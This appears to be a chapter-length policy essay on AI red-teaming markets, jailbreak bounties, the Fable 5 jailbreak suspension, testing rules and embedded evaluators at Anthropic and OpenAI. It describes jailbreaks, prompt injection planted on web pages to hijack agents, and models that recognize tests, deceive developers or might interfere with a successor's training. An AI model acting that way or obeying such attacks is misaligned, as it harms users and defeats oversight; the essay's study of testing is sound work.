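Investors have put more money into companies that use AI to attack ordinary computer networks than into companies that attack AI. Horizon3.ai raised $250 million in August 2026 at a valuation of more than $2 billion, up from $650 million fourteen months earlier. Armadin, whose AI agents also imitate hackers, raised $255.5 million in October, according to Business Standard's *AI cybersec startup Armadin valued at over $2.5 bn* (2026). The CyberWire reports that Tenzai started with $75 million. Goldman (2026) reports that RunSybil raised $40 million, some of it from a fund that Anthropic runs with the investment firm Menlo Ventures. These four companies raised about $620 million in total, compared with about $370 million in the latest rounds of Alice, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan, Irregular and Haize Labs.

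These products do more than a vulnerability scan. Horizon3.ai's software combines weak passwords, configuration mistakes and other small problems into a route that an intruder could use. After a repair, it repeats the attack to check that the fix worked. The company says it has run more than 300,000 tests on live systems without breaking any. That is about 46 for each current customer, whereas the card standard requires one a year.

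If software did some of the testers' work, a proper test could become cheap enough for Larkfield to buy. In the earlier example, Larkfield would pay up to £12,000 more for a proper test than for the £5,000 scan, but the test costs £30,000. That price buys 25 days of work at £1,200 a day. If software did 12 of those days' work for £1,000, the price would fall to £16,600. That is £11,600 more than the scan, which is just within Larkfield's limit, so it would choose the proper test.

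Automation also makes the scan cheaper, and may well cut its price by a larger proportion than that of the more expensive option. Larkfield bases its choice on the difference between the two prices. If the scan's price fell to £500, that difference would widen to £16,100 and Larkfield would go back to buying the scan.

This would do less harm if the cheap test also got better. Suppose a £500 automated test had a 50% chance of finding the serious flaw, instead of the scan's 10%. Larkfield would have even less reason to pay for the human testers, but its customers' expected loss would fall from £27,000 to £15,000, a bigger improvement than most rules about testing could achieve. The proper test would still be better for the customers, reducing their expected loss to £9,000.

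Routine AI red-teaming is even easier to automate, because much of it consists of sending a model many questions and grading the answers. At a minute per question, 30,000 questions cost £100,000 in human labor, but they would cost £300 if software could ask and grade each one for a penny. Companies can already get the basic tools free from Promptfoo or from Garak, a scanner for AI models that NVIDIA supports. Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier* argues that free tools are turning the tests into a commodity, so sellers have to charge for things like dashboards and continuous monitoring. This gives testers another reason to sell protection, such as filters that customers pay for all year.

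Expert judgment is harder to get for free. Software can send Larkfield's assistant questions about doses, but someone who knows medicine has to decide which answers are dangerous, at least until people trust a model to do it. Alice argues that its manual tests of Nova Premier found unusual failures that automated tests would have missed. It has an interest in promoting manual testing, which is expensive, but it also sells automated tests, so it has less reason than most to criticize them. Alice also employs native speakers of dozens of languages, who can recognize threats and insults that a translation would hide.

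How long this advantage will last is uncertain. AI has already improved the flaw reports that the curl project receives. A model that can find a subtle flaw in a program may soon also be able to invent new attacks on other models. That would lower the price of attacks that now take a specialist several hours.

Access will probably stay scarce for longer, because developers control it and have good reasons to give an unreleased model with few safeguards to very few people. Testers of dangerous capabilities also need an environment realistic enough to show what the model can do and secure enough to contain it. Irregular's environment was not secure enough, even though the company had money, skilled staff and the best-known clients in the business.

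## Bounties and disclosure channels for flaws in AI models

A bounty lets people test a model without first winning a contract from its developer. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and dozens of colleagues, recommended that developers try "bias and safety bounties", modeled on software bug bounties. It left open how to set the rewards, judge the entries and publish the findings, and developers have found all of these hard.

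Twitter ran the first well-known bounty for flaws in an AI model in the summer of 2021. It published the code of a tool that cropped users' photographs and gave people about a week to show how the tool could harm someone. The winner, a graduate student named Bogdan Kulynych, generated variations of the same faces and found that the tool favored those that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. He received $3,500. Rumman Chowdhury led the team behind the contest. Twitter disbanded the team after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022.

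Bounties for chatbot flaws came later. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* described the one it was just starting, with rewards of up to $15,000. A year later, Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers. By then, Anthropic was offering $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Google's program excluded jailbreaks, Meta's covered only privacy and security, and DeepSeek had none.

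### What the developers pay for now

OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety flaws in March (OpenAI, 2026). In July, it made its private biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026). *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the terms of Anthropic's jailbreak bounty and Google's program as of about spring 2026.

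| Program | What it covers | Reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account restrictions | From $250 | The public |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak that gets past a preset biology challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | A new technique that gets answers to a preset list of harmful biology questions | Up to $35,000 | Experienced applicants who sign a nondisclosure agreement |
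| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks | Ways around Claude Fable 5's limits on hacking | None announced | Security researchers, through HackerOne |
| Google | AI products that take harmful actions or leak users' data, theft of models | Up to $20,000 | The public |

Most jailbreaks don't qualify for a bounty. OpenAI and Google exclude them from their public programs. Anthropic's policy, dated May 2026, also excludes them from its ordinary security bounty and asks people to report them by email instead. These exclusions are reasonable because anyone can get a chatbot to be rude, and a company that paid for such reports would receive a huge number of them.

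But many flaws are more serious than a rude chatbot and less serious than help with a biological weapon. Suppose a nurse discovers that the model behind Larkfield's assistant will recommend dangerous doses if she claims to be writing a novel. If the model is OpenAI's, her finding isn't on the list. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Jailbreaks seldom have such steps, so this rule excludes many flaws because they are hard to fix, which is a poor reason to discourage reports of them. None of the programs lists the kind of bias that the winning entry in Twitter's contest found, either.

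OpenAI also asks that a reported attack make the agent misbehave at least 50% of the time, which reduces the work of triage. To have a 95% chance of seeing an attack work at least once, a reviewer needs five tries if it works half the time, but 59 if it works one time in twenty. The less reliable attack can still do a lot of damage. If an attacker plants it on a web page that 10,000 agents read, it hijacks about 500 of them. According to the Forum post, the program's detailed rules also accept less reliable attacks with a serious effect, if the hunter can prove the results weren't due to chance.

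The same post found that OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six reports, and that its recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The post's preferred explanation is that the systems are mostly robust already. It may also be that few hunters know about the program, or that OpenAI is strict about what counts. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI does not publish what it accepts and rejects.

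*OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's ordinary software can now earn more than three times the biology reward. The two prizes are for different skills, so the gap doesn't necessarily reflect how much OpenAI cares about each kind of flaw. Still, a break-in would harm OpenAI itself more directly.

### One prize for many prompts

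If a developer paid $500 for every prompt that got a forbidden answer, a bounty hunter who found one working jailbreak could reword it forty times and claim $20,000.

Developers avoid this by setting a fixed test. In the previous round of OpenAI's biology bounty, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026), a hunter had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's questions from an empty chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would receive the full $25,000. OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success but did not promise any.

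OpenAI's five-question test makes a false report much easier to reject. The curl project's maintainers had to read the code to check whether a reported flaw was real, whereas OpenAI can run the prompt and read the five answers. Somebody still has to judge whether the answers would help make a weapon. A jailbreak that works on only four of the questions, or on fifty others that OpenAI didn't choose, may earn nothing.

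Anthropic has published the most about what bounty hunters found. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the company's first program, in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get an older Claude model, protected by new filters, to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten. At the British supplier's rate of £1,600 a day for AI penetration testing, those hours would have cost about £600,000.

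In early 2025, Anthropic ran a public, eight-level jailbreak challenge. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams passed all the levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. The four teams shared $55,000, which works out to about $160 per participant in the challenge. Participants in Anthropic's first program may not have missed anything, since the filters had changed by the time of the challenge, but the later success still shows that a developer should conclude little from one unsuccessful search for flaws.

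The filters then improved. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that by January 2026 people had spent 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts on a newer version without finding a universal jailbreak, though they still found narrower ones. AISI announced a more powerful attack method the following month. SecurityWeek reports that before Fable 5's release in June, hunters in another bounty spent over 1,000 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak.

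This is a good sign for the filters, but it makes the bounty less worthwhile for hunters. For a hunter who values an hour at $30, a guaranteed $50,000 would justify about 1,670 hours of work. If a typical success takes the whole group 3,000 hours, the group loses money on average. Some people will take part anyway, for the challenge or in the hope of a job. But as the models get harder to break, a fixed prize will attract less effort, and "no universal jailbreak found" could eventually mean that the best people stopped looking. Google had some success attracting skilled hunters to its software by raising its top rewards, so OpenAI's doubling of the prize was probably sensible.

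### Why the hunters need an invitation

A hunter who wins a biology bounty holds more dangerous evidence than one who finds a stranger's order through a flaw in Larkfield's order page. The evidence includes detailed answers to questions about biological weapons and a method for getting more. A developer has good reason to want to know who has this material and to stop them from posting it.

Limiting programs to invited participants also keeps the number of reports manageable. According to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic limited entry so that it could give hunters timely feedback. Open programs already need some protection from AI-written reports of the kind that overwhelmed Google's open-source bounty. Anthropic closes false reports from AI or automated scanners and requires a working demonstration. None of the three developers publishes the share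 of its reports that are valid, so outsiders cannot tell whether low-value reports have become a serious problem for them.

Vetting mainly harms newcomers and public knowledge. The hackers of the 1990s had no credentials and got work by posting flaws on Bugtraq. Today, a talented stranger needs experience to get into a jailbreak bounty, and a nondisclosure agreement can then prevent her from showing anyone what she did. The Forum post suggests letting applicants prove themselves in a harmless test environment, which seems like an easy improvement.

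Secrecy also makes the results hard to interpret. 0DIN, a bounty program that Mozilla started, buys jailbreaks of other companies' models, much as iDefense bought flaws in other companies' software. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable 5 on its first day, down from 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. 0DIN benefits when jailbreaks look common, but its figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because a jailbreak can work without being universal or reaching anything very dangerous. A customer who read only 0DIN's announcement would get a very different impression from one who read only Anthropic's.

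### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide three days after its release because of a dispute about one jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of their report and on June 12, 2026 banned foreigners from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on July 1.

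Anthropic found that older and weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also write the demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and only unlocked requests in the "safety margin", the harmless requests that the company blocks as a precaution. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but comparing the results with other models is a sensible test, and others could repeat it because the company named the models.

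Anthropic fixed the problem by training a new filter, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company says the answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also interrupts innocent programming work more often. The problem counted as fixed because the government and the company had agreed on an acceptable failure rate and on how many ordinary users the filter could inconvenience.

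The government and Anthropic had no common scale for judging how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one for jailbreaks that help with hacking, with input from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the last. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to get hold of. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors.

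One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw shortly before that would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner can detect it. Ratings will therefore go out of date as other models improve.

The scale would be a bad way to set rewards, because a hunter could earn less by keeping a technique secret. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets the lowest score for availability, and one that is already public gets the highest. Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how quickly to respond, which avoids this problem, but hunters will surely still cite the scores when negotiating payment.

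A scale won't end arguments about evidence, either. When a researcher publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information, according to Kovacs. Neither side could safely publish the full exchanges if the claim were true, so readers have to decide whom to believe without seeing them.

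### Contests that anyone can enter

Public contests cover some of the flaws that bounties leave out. After leaving Twitter, Chowdhury co-founded Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the 2024 exercise with NIST. Any adult living in the US could enroll in its online round. Kennedy and colleagues describe three targets: the meal planner, the film guide, and a travel adviser that participants tried to push into making factual errors or producing nonsensical plans.

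Thirty of the highest scorers then met at a security conference in October 2024. Working in two teams, they attacked office software that four companies had volunteered. They looked for six kinds of harm from a NIST list and judged whether the list was useful for this work. Humane Intelligence later ran a challenge with Singapore's government on cultural bias, covering nine countries and languages, which a developer's own staff in California would struggle to do well.

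Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such exercises can deliver meaningful results, but their paper includes no count of the failures participants found and mentions no repairs. The Singapore exercise had the benefit of producing data for new tests. For the other exercises, the paper provides stronger evidence that hundreds of people will volunteer than that their work made a product safer.

In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a contest with 11 puzzles, in which players had to extract secrets from AI applications or trick them into wrong decisions. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered. About 98% of active players solved the first puzzle, and 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defense. The median time from starting a first puzzle to solving one was under 20 minutes.

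The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because "active" meant having solved at least one puzzle, and only 42% of those who registered solved the first. The organizers had also built the puzzles to be solvable, so the success rates are little guide to real products. The contest better shows how skill is distributed. Seventy-two people solved every puzzle, but nearly everyone who had solved fewer than ten failed the last one. A company that invites a crowd to attack its assistant will get many duplicate reports of easy flaws and will depend on a small group to find the hard ones, much as Google does in its software bounty.

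Prize money can attract people to look for flaws in AI models. Gray Swan's relaunched competition offers $300,000 for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

### Permission to test, and somewhere to report

The nurse who found the dangerous doses may just want someone to fix the problem, not a prize, and she may worry that reporting it will get her account closed. Her worry is reasonable, since developers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

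In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, added proposals for a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programs with a much broader scope, and a shared center that would pass each report to every developer affected. The same flaw may affect several companies' models, and at present the person who finds it has to work out where to report it at each company.

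CERT handled reports of software flaws in the early 1990s, and hackers remember their reports disappearing there. A similar center for AI flaws would therefore need the power to publish reports when a developer does nothing, as the Zero Day Initiative does when software vendors don't act. Publishing a working biology jailbreak would be reckless, but the center could announce that one exists and how long the developer has known about it.

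Developers have adopted only parts of this. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research under its security policy, and never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But the policy doesn't cover jailbreaks or mention account suspensions. Researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish, and the policy sets no deadline of its own for giving it. Anthropic also reserves "final and sole discretion" to decide who is acting in good faith, an arrangement Longpre and colleagues had criticized two years earlier. The "AI safe harbor" field in HackerOne's record of the policy is blank, but so are most of the optional fields around it.

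Developers have done more to share information about flaws with governments than with the public. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to join a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Larkfield would not learn about a problem with its assistant through either step.

The main objection to a safe harbor is that it could protect the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A criminal who asks for help with an attack can claim to be testing, and the request may look identical to a real tester's. Anthropic has this difficulty with its own customers. It lists penetration testing and bug bounty work among the uses Fable 5 should block until the company has better ways to limit them to people it knows to be legitimate.

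The objection is much stronger against protecting accounts than against a promise not to sue. That promise hardly helps a criminal, because it doesn't bind prosecutors and covers only people who report what they find and cause no harm. An account that stays open is much more useful to him. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers, so that developers don't choose their own critics. Such vetting seems necessary for biology and hacking. But the nurse is asking about painkillers, and a developer could safely let her keep her account while it reads her report.

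## Whether required AI testing is becoming a checkbox

Since 2025, lawmakers, insurers and large customers have begun to ask for evidence that somebody has tested a model, much as the card companies did for payment systems in 2004. The card standard let companies decide how many days of testing to buy, and most of the new AI rules give companies even more discretion. No law requires an AI developer to offer a bounty for jailbreaks.

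### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 kept this duty but postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028.

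The Act does not require an outside tester, but the code of practice that accompanies it does. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act. A developer that signs agrees to have both its own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model. It can skip the external evaluators if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days.

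Both exceptions are reasonable, since a minor update may not need a new outside test and good evaluators are scarce. But the developer first decides for itself whether either exception applies, just as a company under the card standard decides which of its changes are significant. It then has to justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can disagree, provided it has staff who know enough to recognize a weak justification.

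California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When they release a model, they must also summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but a developer could truthfully answer that none were. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a developer that promises little in its framework runs little risk of that fine. A draft from the summer of 2025 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement.

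New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law. It is due to apply from January 1, 2027. At the federal level, developers have only pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. They made that pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company signed.

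None of these laws makes Larkfield test its medicines assistant, but its customers might. A hospital that already asks suppliers about penetration tests can easily add a question about AI red-teaming. An insurer might ask Larkfield to meet AIUC-1, a standard for AI products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote the standard and also arranges insurance for these products. The standard calls for outside experts to test at least every three months for problems such as harmful or invented answers.

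Larkfield's security staff will also come across the OWASP Top 10 for language models, a list of common weaknesses in products built on these models. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance. The first weakness on the list is prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model instructions that override its owner's, sometimes by hiding them in a document the model will read. The list is voluntary, but a customer can ask whether a test covered it.

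| Source of demand | Who must test | Who chooses the tester | What depth it sets | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful models | The developer | Current best methods, with at least 20 business days suggested for most evaluations | The AI Office, and the public if the developer publishes a summary |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers, under their own frameworks | The developer | Whatever the framework promises | The public, with redactions, and a state office for risks from internal use |
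| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large developers, much as in California | The developer | Whatever the framework promises | The public and the state |
| A hospital's questionnaire | The supplier | The supplier | Usually none | The hospital's purchasing or security staff |
| AIUC-1 | A company that wants the certificate | The company | Named topics, tested every three months | An auditor, then customers and insurers |
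| OWASP Top 10 | Nobody, unless a customer asks | The company | None | Whoever asked for the test |

The company under test chooses the tester in every row, and nobody can reject its choice in advance, whereas the authority can in a threat-led bank test. The code's 20 business days are also shorter than the 12 weeks EU rules require for the attack on a bank, though a bank test covers a whole organization.

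AIUC-1 may be less likely than the questionnaire to become a checkbox, because an insurer pays when a product causes harm and so has some reason to want a hard test. The hospital may suffer too, but its purchasing staff mostly need a completed form. But insurers compete for customers, and one that demands an expensive test could lose Larkfield to one that doesn't.

### Ten categories and 300 questions

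Suppose the hospital asks whether Larkfield has tested its assistant against the OWASP Top 10. Larkfield runs a free tool that sends 30 attacks in each category, 300 in all, and none succeeds. By the earlier calculation, 300 failed attacks rule out an overall success rate above about 1%. In any single category, though, 30 failed attacks rule out only a success rate above about 10%, and they rule out even less if many are rewordings of the same idea.

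Larkfield can still tell the hospital that it covered all ten categories and found nothing. To get the 1% bound for each category, it would need 3,000 attacks in total. At a penny each, these would cost £30, so cost is a poor reason to run the smaller test. The test also lacked a person who understands medicines and would think of attacks that are not in the tool, and adding one would cost more.

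An automated run is less suspicious in AI testing than a scan sold as a penetration test, because software is often the only affordable way to measure how often a model fails. But a seller misleads the customer when it calls the run red-teaming and lets the hospital believe that a person tried to outwit the assistant. There seems to be no study of how often this happens, and no equivalent of the interviews with British penetration testers and their clients. The incentives are the same as in penetration testing, and Alice's promise of a "green light" for the launch committee suggests that sellers know what some buyers want. This is a reason to expect checkbox testing of AI products, but only weak evidence that it is already common.

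### How long outsiders get with a new model

The evidence about frontier developers is better, and some of it is worrying. In 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had tested an earlier model, o1, more thoroughly. METR thought more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the models, so the short test may have made them look less dangerous than they were. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

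Even a longer test just before release comes too late for some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested the finished version of a model shortly before its public release. By then the developer's staff may have been using it for months. A model that misbehaves could do some of its worst damage in that period, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. A test of the finished model also cannot show whether the developer monitors all internal use of the model or how the developer responds to an alarm. The model may also recognize that it is being tested, as Anthropic's figures on Mythos 5.2 suggest.

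OpenAI describes its practice more favorably, saying that since GPT-4 it has given outsiders early versions of models before release and let them use their own methods. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered topics such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. Both accounts can be right, because a version that is early relative to the release date may still be nearly finished. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants the deeper access it recommends, so it has an interest in finding the old kind inadequate. Its argument about timing is still convincing, because testers can't find out what a model did months earlier by examining it later.

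System cards usually include little about test conditions. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use only public information and products, and readers often cannot tell how evaluators ran a test or whether anyone softened the bad results. Developers under pressure to release a model may also push their own safety teams to approve it early or narrow a test's scope, as British public bodies reportedly did with their penetration tests.

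Some outside tests have clearly been more than a formality. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them. A company that only wanted a document would have had no reason to let capable government testers look for problems. It is hard to show that testing has become shallower overall, since there was very little outside testing of AI models a few years ago. In the o3 case, one developer gave one evaluator less time than before, and in 2026 a few evaluators got far more access than anyone had then.

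### A label for how much the auditor checked

A hospital can't tell from a penetration test report whether the tester worked for three days or fifteen. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid this problem in AI by attaching one of four AI Assurance Levels to every audit of a frontier developer. Readers would learn from the level how much the auditor had taken on trust, but not how safe the developer was, so a badly run company could receive a very thorough audit.

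At the first level, an auditor relies heavily on what the developer provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular AI system. No one in the industry was doing better than this when the proposal came out in January 2026. At the second level, the auditor sees more private information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organization. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out that the company was deceiving it about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to do an audit at the third or fourth level. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier developers generally, and recommend that those closest to the state of the art move to the second soon.

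If a developer claims to monitor everything its models do inside the company, an auditor at the first level might read the developer's description of the monitor and test the model the developer provides. At the second level, the auditor might also interview the engineers and compare their records with the description. At the fourth, it would need a way to verify that the developer had not hidden another computer cluster. This example is mine, but it shows why the top levels need new technology as well as more cooperation.

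The labels would help a customer who wants a thorough audit and can't recognize one, but they could do less for a customer who just needs the label. If governments start to ask for a second-level audit, developers will look for the auditor who awards that level for the least work, unless somebody checks the auditors. The levels also need standards for developers to meet, because verifying that a developer did what it promised in its framework shows little if it promised very little.

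### METR moves in at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. He asked other developers to do the same and compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. In October, six METR employees began working there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can remove confidential details from what they publish but cannot veto it.

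METR soon used this access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

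These findings are good evidence against the idea that outside testing has become a formality. Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted METR to correct its risk report, and METR published the correction within weeks of moving in. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of Claude Opus 4.6 automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published both its original review and an updated one. By contrast, a penetration tester who thinks a client has misdescribed its security can usually tell only the client.

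But readers could not see much of what persuaded METR. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the October assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, but withholding such information also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. The loss matters more because much of the missing evidence had several possible interpretations, and outside experts might have read it differently.

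METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than silent deletion, and a similar rule would have been useful when CREST withheld the full report on its leaked exams. Readers still have to take the main conclusion largely on trust, as they do with other credence goods.

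Whether METR deserves that trust is disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it does not, mainly because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

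METR's conduct is better evidence about its independence than its friendships are, and it publicly contradicted Anthropic twice in 2026, the second time after Gyges wrote. The complaint that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could end METR's access over an unwelcome report, whereas a bank cannot expel its supervisor for one, and METR could then do little except announce it. The announcement would be embarrassing, so METR has some protection while people are paying attention. That protection is weakest when a developer is hiding something worse than the embarrassment, which is also when it matters most.

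### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix findings before anyone publishes them. Coordinated disclosure also gives software vendors this time, but the Zero Day Initiative sets them a deadline.

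In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the frankest account of the terms, including some that its staff presumably wanted to change.

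A Transluce team has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. The team can see several models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many records of earlier tests. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's and hopes for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

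| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks and safety practices, with employee-like access | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can say that it did |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence before publishing what employees say |
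| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar problems | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

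The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most troubling of these limits. Apollo's argument for working inside a developer is that some of the worst risks arise before a model is released. If Transluce finds such a risk in an internal-only model, it can tell OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but it cannot tell the public. Findings from bank tests also stay private, for good reason, but they go to a public authority that can demand repairs.

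Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer engagement, in which six people will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. A rule about employees' statements could still limit what readers learn. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way. The rule keeps rumors out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an awkward fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it did.

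Many safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors when nobody was forcing it to choose any. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

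Earlier in the year, METR had carried out a less intrusive assessment of four developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a month in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. The companies had to approve any private information METR disclosed, but METR said the report left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Confidentiality restricted this report less than the October assessment, probably because METR had seen less confidential information. Deeper access can therefore make a report harder for outsiders to check.

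None of this resembles a checkbox purchase, because a company that wanted only a document would not let six people work inside it for four months. But the deeper arrangements cover only two developers, both of which agreed voluntarily. In penetration testing, the checkbox problem came from companies that bought tests because they had to, and the laws that might bring such buyers into AI testing are still new.

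### Who should pick and pay the auditors?

Anthropic's other large evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work. Their combined investment would average about $400 million a year, more than the latest funding rounds of Alice, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan, Irregular and Haize Labs combined.

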